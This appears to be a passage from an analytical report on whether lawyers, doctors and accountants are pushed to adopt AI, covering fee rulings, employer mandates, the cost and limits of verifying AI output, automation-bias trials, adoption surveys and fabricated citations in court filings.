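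AI was not the main reason for refusing the research charge. According to CAN-TECH Law's *Nine Hundred Dollar legal research charge disallowed on costs motion* (2019), the plaintiff complained that the cases were available free online, and the judge thought the dispute needed only basic legal knowledge. CRIV Blog's *In Canada, Artificial Intelligence is coming… for your legal research fees?* (2018) describes the remark about AI as probably dicta, meaning a comment that was not essential to the decision and does not bind later judges.

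Two courts rejected similar arguments in 2026. In *Flux Drive Inc. v. Rong* (McHugh, 2026), a company sued three defendants in Colorado for stealing trade secrets, but the court dismissed them for lack of jurisdiction. Colorado law then required the company to pay their legal fees, $183,000 according to Law360's *10th Circ. Backs Fee Award In Trade Secret Fight*. The company argued that the defence lawyers should have billed less because they had used AI. The defendants replied that lawyers had checked all the AI-assisted research and that the company could not identify any inflated billing entries.

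The federal appeals court upheld the fees on 30 October. Colliander reports that the court accepted that AI can reduce the hours a case needs, but noted that lawyers must still verify the cases they cite. It put the burden of proof on the party who says the bill is too high, and the company had offered no evidence. In February the same court had ordered a lawyer to pay an opponent $1,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

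Mr Justice Richards took a similar view in the English Patents Court, according to Lee's *AI and Legal Costs* (2026). One side wanted him to reduce its opponent's budget for disclosing documents because AI should make disclosure cheaper, and he declined to do so on that basis.

A party who wants a court to cut fees because of AI has to show how long the work would have taken with AI, including the checking. A client suing over a lawyer's failure to use AI has to prove something very similar. Few people can do either without measurements of how the tool performs on comparable work.

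Courts have also cut fees when lawyers relied on AI unwisely. The Cuddy Law Firm asked a federal judge in New York for $113,484 and used ChatGPT to support its hourly rates. The judge called the use of ChatGPT "utterly and unusually unpersuasive" and awarded $53,050, according to ABA Journal's *Use of ChatGPT to support fee bid is 'utterly and unusually unpersuasive'*.

The English High Court was more favourable to AI in a November 2026 case that Lee also describes. Two tenants in their seventies, who could not afford a lawyer, had paid £124 a month for a year for an AI legal research tool and overturned a possession order. The judge let them recover the £1,488 from their landlord but substantially reduced their claim for their own time. Lawyers may find it harder to charge for many hours of research when their opponents can buy a year's use of an AI research tool for that price.

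The fee rulings of 2026 put little pressure on lawyers who work without AI. Courts may rule differently once someone presents good evidence of the hours AI saves. Opinion 512's footnote on fees and the New York task force's fee guideline both suggest this.

### Employers who set targets

The law firm A&O Shearman is investing $1.1 billion in AI over five years and requires each practice group to spend at least 3% of its billable time building its own AI tools, according to Colliander. For a group of 20 lawyers who each bill 1,800 hours a year, that is at least 1,080 hours a year. The target covers building tools, so a group could meet it and still test them carefully, and could count the testing as part of the building.

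*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that Shopify calls effective use of AI a fundamental expectation of every employee, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not take up the tools. Software developers generally need no licence, so unlike licensed professionals they have no licensing board and no professional duty of competence. In 2026, more than 70% of them nevertheless reported using AI every day.

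He and colleagues studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted). The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

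The doubling the company wanted came only in the tenth month. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Output barely changed when the order went out, but it rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience. He et al. compared each developer with coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI had raised output by a factor of about 1.5 by the end. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and the researchers could not tell how much of it was due to AI.

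The estimate is uncertain because developers did not start at random times. The order itself seems to have prompted most of them to try the newer of the two tools. Employer pressure can therefore spread a tool quickly, even if the benefits take much longer to arrive.

Reviewing did not keep up. Other developers normally read a pull request before the company accepts it. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The company handled most of the difference with automated review:

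| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues took this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but pointed out that many defects and later maintenance problems don't lead to reversals. The company was also not typical, because it was unusually keen on AI and had many new projects, where the gains were largest.

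Public code from AI developers shows a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed roughly 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among a group the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably because they run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

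### How much the duty adds

A profession can adopt AI quickly without a licensing duty, as software developers did. Clients and employers can drive rapid adoption by themselves, and so can the usefulness of the tools. Code review at He's company shows that adoption can also outpace human checking without a conduct rule encouraging it.

The comparison leaves open whether the competence duty speeds up adoption among lawyers and doctors, because developers would probably have adopted AI faster in any case. Developers can run a program to see whether it works and undo a bad change, but a lawyer can't test a brief this way before a judge reads it. Developers also have fewer secrets to protect. Because of these differences, lawyers could adopt AI more slowly than developers even if the duty is pushing them to adopt it.

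It would be hard to isolate the duty's effect by comparing states, as Frakes did with changes in malpractice law. Many states adopted comment 8 well before ChatGPT existed, so adoption dates are of little help in studying generative AI. Lawyers in the ten or so states without the comment may owe the same duty.

A large accounting firm would offer a clearer test, because its licensed auditors and unlicensed consultants work for the same employer and can often use the same tools. If the consultants adopted AI for research and drafting as quickly as the auditors did, the licence would be very unlikely to explain the auditors' adoption. The firm would have to compare similar tasks, because auditors also answer to audit regulators.

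On the evidence so far, the duty probably accounts for only a small part of the pressure to adopt AI. Banks ask for AI savings as a condition of bidding, and companies dismiss engineers who refuse to use AI. In contrast, the ABA accepts a lawyer's reasoned decision not to use it, and insurers report no claims for non-use. The duty is more likely to matter to the last lawyers to adopt, who have resisted pressure from clients and rivals but may give way once not using AI seems legally risky.

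Professional duties also slow adoption. Nobody at the software company stood to lose a licence when the share of changes reviewed by humans fell from 89% to 68%. The New York lawyer signs her brief and is responsible for every citation in it. That gives her a strong reason to keep reading the cases, however many briefs AI helps her write, although a client who will pay for only half her hours puts pressure on her to stop.

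## What it takes to verify AI work, and what it costs

The New York lawyer's client will pay for only half her usual hours, so she has to decide which checks to skip. The quickest checks catch invented cases, and the slowest find precedents that the AI assistant left out.

### Four kinds of checking

A lawyer can start by confirming that each source exists. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the bad citations in American court filings into five types: a case that does not exist, a case name that does not match its reference, a wrong page number, a quotation that does not appear in the judgment, and a real case that does not support the lawyer's claim. Looking up a citation in a legal database exposes an invented case or a mismatched name. She can usually find a real case within a minute, but proving that a case does not exist takes longer, because the database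 may not include every case. A lookup will not reveal an altered quotation or a misstated ruling.

To find those, she has to read the source and check that it supports the claim. Even a careful reader can end up with a wrong answer, because the source may be out of date or a better one may contradict it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how often this happens in dermatology. They built CORA, an AI system that answers medical questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. When at least two of them thought a citation supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the other questions, so about one supported answer in fourteen was still wrong.

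Testing a tool on a sample of work gives a lawyer only an error rate, which includes omissions only if she has done the sample tasks thoroughly herself.

Redoing the task is the slowest of the four checks and the only one that reliably finds omissions. Williams (2026), a researcher who works for New York's courts, separates errors of commission from errors of omission in *From Process to Evidence*, an analysis of the state's rules on legal AI. A reader can see a fabricated citation, which is an error of commission, on the page and look it up. But nothing in a brief points to a precedent that it lacks, so Williams argues that even careful review of the brief cannot reveal the gap. He reports that a New York judge has identified one such omission, ignoring the state's own controlling appellate decisions, as a major problem with AI-generated filings.

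Omissions may also be more common than hallucinations. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries that found hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. A summary can reverse its source's meaning even if every statement in it is accurate. For example, a summary that records a surgeon's recommendation to operate but omits the patient's refusal would mislead the next doctor.

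Omissions are easier to find when the source is a fixed set of pages, such as the transcript of a witness's testimony, because software can compare the summary with it. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes this approach, drawing a reviewer's attention to omissions and unsupported claims. Omissions in legal research are harder to find because nobody has a list of the cases that matter. The New York lawyer could spend twenty minutes looking through later decisions that cite her main precedent. She would find some missing cases, but not an argument that neither she nor the assistant had thought of.

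Redoing a task also works as a check only if the person does it well. In a late 2025 experiment on complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, physicians chose the best treatment in only 47.1% of the decisions they made without AI advice (*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, 2026). A doctor who disagrees with the AI about such a case learns that at least one of them is wrong, but not which.

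### The sampling test in Opinion 512

How far a lawyer can rely on the contract test in Opinion 512 depends on how many summaries she checks. If the tool gets a share p of summaries wrong and she checks n at random, her chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)^n. If she finds none, the 95% upper bound on the tool's error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest rate that would still give her a clean sample one time in twenty.

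After 50 checks without an error, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%, so the tool could still be getting 58 summaries in every 1,000 wrong. It may well be much more accurate, but 50 checks aren't enough to establish that. Lowering the bound to about 1% takes roughly 300 error-free checks. At 20 minutes a contract, that is 100 hours of reading, and if she has 1,000 contracts, she will have read almost a third of them. One error among the first 50 would raise the bound to about 9%.

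The calculation also assumes that she picked the sample at random from the same kind of work. If she reads the 50 shortest contracts, she learns little about the 90-page leases. An article in the National Law Review criticised the ABA committee for leaving this out, along with the importance of the contracts and the consequences of missing a provision. Unless she also grades mistakes by severity, a summary that misspells a party's name counts the same as one that omits the other side's right to cancel.

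The results of even a good test become unreliable over time. Williams notes that AI models change continuously, and that their performance is often unstable within a single named version. An update can invalidate the lawyer's test without her knowing. If the vendor updated the model every three months and she repeated the 300 checks each time, testing would take her 400 hours a year. The law also changes, so a tool that stays the same can start to give outdated answers.

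Williams goes further and argues that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents at all, because each is a particular piece of writing. That is a fair objection to sampling briefs, since each makes a different argument, but it is too sweeping for contract summaries. Summarizing a thousand similar contracts is a repeated task, and sampling suits it much as it suits the older software that sorts documents by relevance.

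### How accurate the tools are

A 2024 Stanford study found that commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. Writers still quote these figures, but the study tested a few products as they were two years ago.

More recent tests of general chatbots do not show steady improvement. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. Early models fabricated around 25% of citations. The best model from mid-2024 fabricated 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, fabricated 6.57%. If the errors were independent, a brief with twenty citations would contain at least one fabrication about 22% of the time at the lower rate and 74% at the higher one. Newer models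 also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

ChatGPT's free users got these models by default, so the rates may not apply to the New York lawyer's research service. The study also doesn't cover the models of 2026. But it does show that she can't assume a newer model needs less checking.

Errors also cluster where the law has changed. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading models on Indian law. They did well on established contract principles and older cases, but their rate of confidently wrong answers reached 31.7% on recent changes to legislation, such as a 2018 amendment to the law on specific performance of contracts. A lawyer who tested such a model only on settled questions would get a good impression of it and no warning of these errors.

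Lawyers might also use AI to do the checking. Liu and colleagues built a 1,300-item test by planting errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and adding AI-written descriptions of rulings. They then gave several models access to legal databases and asked them to find the errors. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, including 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misstated rulings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Judging from its overall score, about six in ten of its alarms were false, and each would require a lawyer to recheck a case she had cited correctly. The five types of planted error did not include omissions, so the test does not show whether an AI checker would notice a missing precedent.

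In medicine, AI accuracy on exam-style questions is now high. Chanda and colleagues report that GPT-5 alone correctly answered 92.7% of multiple-choice dermatology questions and 77.1% of open-ended questions about case reports published after its training ended. With CORA's search of the medical literature, it scored 93.0% and 80.5%. The two sets of questions have different formats, so the gap between their scores does not measure how much harder new cases are. The comparison also left out every question for which CORA could not find enough evidence. These made up more than half of each set, and they are likely the kind doctors most want help with.

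### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Human review works only if the reviewer notices the mistakes, and randomised trials suggest that many reviewers do not. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and was free to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

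Physicians who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the cases without planted errors, the flawed advice lowered physicians' scores by about 28 points on each case that had one. The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better by ignoring ChatGPT. Users would also soon stop trusting a tool that was wrong half the time, but they get little practice in catching mistakes from one that is wrong once in fifty cases.

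Reading an AI's sources can mislead the person checking its work. In Chanda's study, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, saw the answers and citations of an AI system called CORA, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones, mostly after seeing a persuasive citation. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers are small, but the gap is very large, and these physicians were doing what a diligent checker should do.

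Greater suspicion also has a drawback. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that misleading advice cut correct answers from 51.0% to 43.9% on a professional dermatology task, and from 51.2% to 34.0% on an art task for non-experts. In the art task, people who did better when the advice was misleading tended to do worse when it was right.

The working conditions that clients and employers create affect how well people check AI work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that trained pathologists in an online experiment relied on AI more under time pressure, while experience seemed to reduce their reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A lawyer who has a Friday deadline and whose client has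 cut her bill in half is short of time and isn't paid for extra checking.

Experience does not remove the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On the mammograms with wrong suggestions, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Warnings also have limited effects. According to Scientific American, researchers at Boston University told students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students then checked its summaries more often, but not its mathematics.

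Some trials find a clear benefit from AI and only weak evidence of harm. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial in which 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. With an AI assistant listening and suggesting diagnoses, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% without it, but consultations took 10.7% longer. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. That difference was not statistically significant. The research team included staff of the company that makes the assistant, and the unaided doctors could not look anything up.

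A doctor's review may not make an AI's diagnoses more accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors with AI did better than doctors with ordinary resources, but not better than the AI by itself. Two earlier trials with GPT-4 suggested the same. If that holds in real clinics, a rule that doctors must review AI output will make clear who is responsible but may not reduce mistakes.

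There is less evidence about lawyers, and most of it comes from students. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised study of about 100 law students. Using AI to synthesise legal materials improved their work by 50% to 70%. When they later used AI to revise their own memos, weak drafts often got better, but some students accepted changes that made strong drafts worse.

### What an hour of checking is worth

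A lawyer deciding how long to check AI work weighs her time against the consequences of an error. In a hypothetical example, a task takes her four hours by hand, or half an hour with AI plus the time she spends checking.

| How she does the task | Total hours | Hours saved | Chance that an error survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 4 | 0 | not specified |
| AI, then a two-hour check | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1% |
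| AI, then a half-hour check | 1 | 3 | 5% |
| AI, then redoing the task | 4.5 | −0.5 | not specified |

Cutting the check from two hours to half an hour saves another 1.5 hours, worth $600 at $400 an hour, but raises the chance that an error survives by four percentage points. The shorter check saves money on average only if an error costs less than $15,000, because 4% of $15,000 is $600.

Now suppose that the lawyer bears only a fifth of the loss from a harmful error. The client may never discover the mistake, or may be unable to prove that it changed the outcome, and an insurer may pay part of any damages. The shorter check then costs the lawyer, on average, a fifth of 4%, or 0.8% of the loss. That is less than $600 unless the loss is at least $75,000.

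When an error would cost between $15,000 and $75,000, the lawyer gains by checking less, but she and her client together are worse off. If an error would cost $40,000, for example, the shorter check saves $600 of her time and adds $1,600 to the expected loss. She bears $320 of that loss and comes out $280 ahead, while the remaining $1,280 falls on the client and perhaps the insurer. If she passes the saving on through a lower bill, the client sees the lower bill but not the added risk, and can still end up worse off.

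A lawyer's share of the loss also depends on the type of error, since an invented citation is easier to trace to her than a missed precedent. Her incentives therefore make her careful about errors that are easy to find but give her little reason to look for omissions, which are hard to find.

Professionals also have to guess the figures in the table. To know that a half-hour check lets through 5% of errors rather than 2%, the lawyer would have to redo many tasks after checking them. Williams points out that existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail, but not how likely a reviewer is to catch the failures.

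### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* that checking uses up most of what lawyers gain from AI. If he is right, the check in the example would grow towards three and a half hours, at which point AI would save no time. He reasons that AI models do not comprehend whether facts are accurate and that users can't see how a tool reached its answer. Because lawyers must stand by everything they produce, he concludes that they have to verify AI output exhaustively. He also thinks that lawyers need to check more as they trust AI more, since the more a lawyer relies on AI, the more its mistakes harm her clients.

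Yuvaraj presents this as a hypothesis and did not measure how long checking takes. A critic in Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) made this the main complaint, and also objected that he relied on outdated studies and on general chatbots that no competent lawyer should use for research. The critic argued that lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and that editing a decent draft is quicker than writing one. People also make mistakes, such as relying on summaries of cases they have not read and copying citations from old documents.

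A British lawyer replied in the comments that disproving an invented case can take a long time, a problem that textbooks do not cause. The lawyer also said that checking has to cover what AI leaves out as much as what it puts in. This point about omissions is the best argument for Yuvaraj's view. A partner who worries that a junior's memo missed something can ask which searches the junior ran and why he stopped, but an AI tool may not give a reliable account of its search.

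The critic is right that a fair comparison needs the error rate of people working by hand, which the invented example leaves out. If the lawyer made a serious mistake in 3% of tasks by hand, AI with a two-hour check would be faster and safer, and AI with a half-hour check would be faster but less safe. Human error rates can be high. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled for the creditor because the debtor did not respond. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and 10% should have led to a smaller judgment. The court's attorneys had about four minutes for each case.

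The same team's experiment counts against the paradox, at least for some work. They built an AI tool that checks case files, which average about 55 pages, against seven legal requirements and highlights the passages behind each recommendation. In a controlled study, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the tool. Those with it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster, even though they had to review the AI's recommendations. The gains were largest for requirements that involved searching many documents, where errors fell by up to 62%.

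This task suited AI because the questions were the same in every case, all the evidence was in the file, and a student could check a highlighted passage in seconds. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 206 law students that suggests why the design matters. Highlighting the relevant parts of a legal complaint cut the students' time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. To check a summary, students have to go back to the source, which they are already reading when they use highlights.

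The paradox therefore seems to hold for some tasks but not others. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) separates tasks by their stakes, with light checking for low-stakes tasks and heavy checking for core legal work. The Los Angeles experiment suggests that the time it takes to find the evidence matters at least as much, since the check was quick even though a wrongful judgment can lead to someone losing part of their wages. The New York lawyer's brief is high-stakes and slow to check, so Yuvaraj may well be right about work like hers.

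### Where checking has become cheap

Checking takes the least effort where a computer can do it with certainty. In mathematics, a person or an AI can write a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker then tests whether each step follows from the ones before it. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes using a large language model (LLM) this way as "LLM proposes, verifier disposes". The checker rejects every proof that contains a mistake, so the model does not have to be reliable.

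The same method works for software. Someone writes down exactly what a program must do, an AI writes a proof that the program does it, and the checker accepts or rejects the proof, often within minutes. Nobody has to estimate the AI's error rate, and the method still works after the model is updated because the checker tests every proof. A lawyer who relied on a sample of contract summaries would need a new sample after an update.

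Omissions can still occur in the description of what the program must do. If a hospital specifies that its dosing software must never exceed a maximum dose but forgets to mention patients with kidney disease, a correct proof will not protect those patients. A person still has to check the description, but it is usually much shorter than the program and needs checking only once for each version.

*Closing the Loop* proposes something similar for law, with legal claims written in a formal language that a computer can check. It acknowledges that legal questions, unlike most mathematical ones, often have competing interpretations. A tax rule that removes an allowance above a fixed income would translate easily, but a rule that requires "reasonable care" would not, because two good lawyers can read it differently and no program could settle which reading is right.

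## Whether adoption is ahead of checking

Most of the lawyers, doctors and accountants who answered surveys in 2026 use AI at work. Researchers have collected much less data on how these professionals check its output. The available figures on policies and training suggest that many employers let staff use AI before deciding how they should. But those figures don't measure checking itself, since a lawyer whose firm has no AI policy may still read every case she cites.

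### How many professionals use AI

The State Bar of Texas (2026) surveyed lawyers in its state. 8am (2026), which sells software to law firms, surveyed about 1,300 legal professionals, in September and October 2025 according to LawNext (2026). Two legal publishers, Law360 and Bloomberg Law, describe their own surveys in *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) and *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), respectively.

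The main source on doctors is the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which 1,692 American doctors answered in January and February. CPA Trendlines' *Accountants Race to Tame AI before AI Outruns the Practice* (2026) collects results on accountants from professional bodies and software companies. The Australian news site FST describes a 2025 poll of more than 2,800 chartered accountants worldwide.

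| Survey | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| State Bar of Texas | Lawyers who use AI | 62% |
| 8am | Legal professionals who use general AI tools for work | 69% |
| 8am | Legal professionals who use AI tools made for lawyers | 42% |
| Law360 | Law-firm lawyers who use AI at least once a week | 70% |
| Law360 | Law-firm lawyers who use AI three or more times a week | 47% |
| Bloomberg Law | Lawyers who use AI at work | 83% |
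| American Medical Association | Doctors who use AI for at least one task in their practice | 72% |
| American Medical Association | Doctors who use AI to help with diagnosis | 17% |
| CPA Trendlines | Accountants who use AI regularly | 98% |
| CPA Trendlines | Accountants who use AI in client service | 88% |
| FST | Chartered accountants who use AI for client services (2025) | 17% |

Use of AI has grown quickly. In Texas, 30% of lawyers used it in 2024, and that share had more than doubled by 2026. The share of doctors using it for at least one task rose from 38% in 2023 to 48% in 2024. In a Law360 survey cited by Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

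Broad survey questions produce high figures for AI use. A doctor who asks AI to summarise a journal article and a doctor who asks it what is wrong with a patient both count towards the 72%. Summaries of research and standards of care are the most common use, at 39%. The two figures for accountants' client work are even further apart. Use may have grown since the 2025 poll, but the gap may also come from a broad question, because an accountant who has ChatGPT polish an email to a client could count that as client service.

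Headlines can make the gap look wider by overstating adoption. The American Medical Association's press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) puts the share of doctors who use AI in their practices at 81%, more than double the 38% of 2023. But that 81% includes nine percentage points of doctors who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Without them, the 2026 figure is 72%, which is comparable with the 2023 figure and a little less than double it.

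Even the lower figures are well above those for other workers. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reported that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily. According to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December, a quarter of US businesses use AI, but that counts a firm with a thousand AI users the same as a shop with one.

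### Why surveys probably overstate use

People interested in AI are more likely to answer questions about it, so surveys can overstate adoption. Suppose half of 1,000 lawyers use AI, and 20% of the users but only 10% of the others fill in a questionnaire. The organisers receive 100 answers from users and 50 from non-users, and report that 67% of lawyers use AI. This problem affects surveys by bar associations as well as those by vendors.

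Vendors also have a commercial interest in high numbers, and some word their results generously. LexisNexis' *2025–26 Australian Legal AI Survey Report* (2026) reports that 69% of legal professionals are "using or planning to use" generative AI, which includes people who only plan to use it. The foreword to Thomson Reuters' *Actionable insights for tax and audit firm leaders* gives a figure of 81% for regular use and warns that the real risk for accounting firms is "not moving fast enough". Both companies sell AI products to the professions they surveyed.

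Such numbers can be used in arguments about negligence. In a column that Legaltech Monitor reprinted as *Are you committing malpractice if you don’t use AI?* (2025), Nicole Black, a lawyer who works for the company now called 8am, cited its finding that 31% of legal professionals used generative AI. She argued that as lawyers came to rely on the tools for their accuracy and efficiency, not using them could become negligent "in the very near future". She described the 31% as using AI in their daily workflows, but 8am's 2026 report describes them only as using it for work.

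An expert witness could also cite Bloomberg Law's 83% as evidence of custom. A judge would need to ask how many of those lawyers use AI for the task in dispute. Otherwise, lawyers who use AI only to tidy up emails would help set the standard of care for legal research, which could drift towards a practice that most lawyers have not adopted.

### The reasons people give

Bloomberg Law found that competition is the main reason law firms adopt AI. Heidrick, who also works for 8am, suggests the same in a D.C. Bar article, because 58% of firms with more than 20 lawyers have adopted AI even though their policies and training lag behind. In accounting, the pressure comes partly from the profession's own association, whose executive vice president, Tom Hood, said that accountants must adopt AI or risk becoming irrelevant (Bloomberg Tax, *Accounting Industry Forecasts Bright Future With AI Adoption*,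 2026). All three emphasise commercial reasons over professional duties.

The Texas survey suggests that professional duties discourage some lawyers from using AI. Among those who choose not to use it, 59% cited ethical concerns, more than any other reason. Those concerns could range from client confidentiality to unease about the technology, so these lawyers may not have been thinking of the conduct rules. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that lawyers adopt AI because they fear breaching those rules.

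Texas added technology to its own comment on competence in 2019. The comment was in force for both surveys, so it alone cannot explain why use doubled between them. It might still have contributed, for example if lawyers applied the existing duty to a new tool. A stronger test would ask the same questions of lawyers in states with and without the comment and follow both groups over time. The Texas survey has no comparison group.

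Doctors say they want evidence before they adopt AI. In the American Medical Association's survey, 88% rated it important that a trusted body had validated a tool's safety and effectiveness and would keep monitoring it. Only 44% rated it important that other doctors they knew were using the tool, though people may underestimate how much their colleagues influence them. Doctors also ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory changes that would make them more likely to adopt AI, which suggests that legal uncertainty is slowing adoption.

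### Policies, training and testing

Most law firms had no formal AI policy or training programme when 8am conducted its survey, according to LawNext. While 69% of individuals used general AI tools for work, only 46% of firms had introduced them, so some lawyers were probably using tools their firm had never examined. Heidrick reports that 19% of firms called themselves "very prepared" for the changes AI will bring over the next five years. CPA Trendlines found that one in five accounting firms has an AI strategy.

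Law360's *The 2026 AI Survey* (2026) is more encouraging, as most of its respondents had received AI training. This can be consistent with 8am's figure, which counts firms, because a few large firms that train their staff may employ a large share of lawyers. Someone who practises alone, like the New York lawyer, has no employer to train her.

Of the doctors who answered, 27% had received no AI training from any source, and only about 8% said they had received a lot (11% of those who had received any).

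Some firms put checking first. BCLP, a large international law firm, said its lawyers were eager to use AI but its own vetting, training and governance were slowing adoption, according to Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows*. A survey would count BCLP as a slow adopter without showing that caution was the cause.

But a policy does not guarantee that anyone follows it. In January 2026, the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in the Delaware Court of Chancery, told the court that their opponents' brief contained made-up quotations. The next day the opposing lawyer admitted that he had revised the brief with AI and had not verified its citations. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). His firm had a written AI policy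 and had trained over 200 staff members, and he led its AI subcommittee (Brinsa, 2026). The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

In 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the UK, reviewed how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools, including AI, and found that they did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. Without that monitoring, a firm can't tell whether its auditors now catch more errors or fewer, even if it tested a tool carefully before approving it. Checking is getting harder, because software vendors are building AI agents into the audit and accounting programs that firms already use, according to *Will 2026 be AI's year?* (2026), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW).

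In medicine, AI has been adopted both before and after independent testing. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis prediction model that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. The model had a 63% chance of ranking a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Swedish researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening or to screening with AI support. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%, with no sign that more cancers were missed and surfaced later. A hospital that adopts that system for the same kind of screening has trial evidence to support its decision.

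The hardest thing to find out is how often professionals check individual outputs. The American Medical Association's published results cover training, privacy and liability, but not how often doctors compare an AI summary with its source. Asking would not help much, since few professionals would admit to skipping the check. Records would be more reliable. A law firm's research service typically logs which cases a lawyer opens, so the firm could compare that list with the cases cited in her brief. An unopened case would not prove that she had relied on AI, since she may already have known it, but a rising share of unopened cases would be a warning.

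### Fabricated citations in court

The best-known evidence of unchecked AI work is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It held 2,334 cases in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and sometimes if AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He does not try to track every false citation.

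Most of the entries involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, downloaded the database in October and counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) reports that 64% of his 100 British entries involved self-represented people and 18% involved lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee includes suspected and disputed errors, and he warns that his collection does not show which group makes more mistakes.

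People who represent themselves owe no professional duty of competence, but they also file AI work without checking it, so the duty cannot be the main cause of such filings. Cost, haste and trust in a fluent answer are enough to produce them, and all three affect lawyers too.

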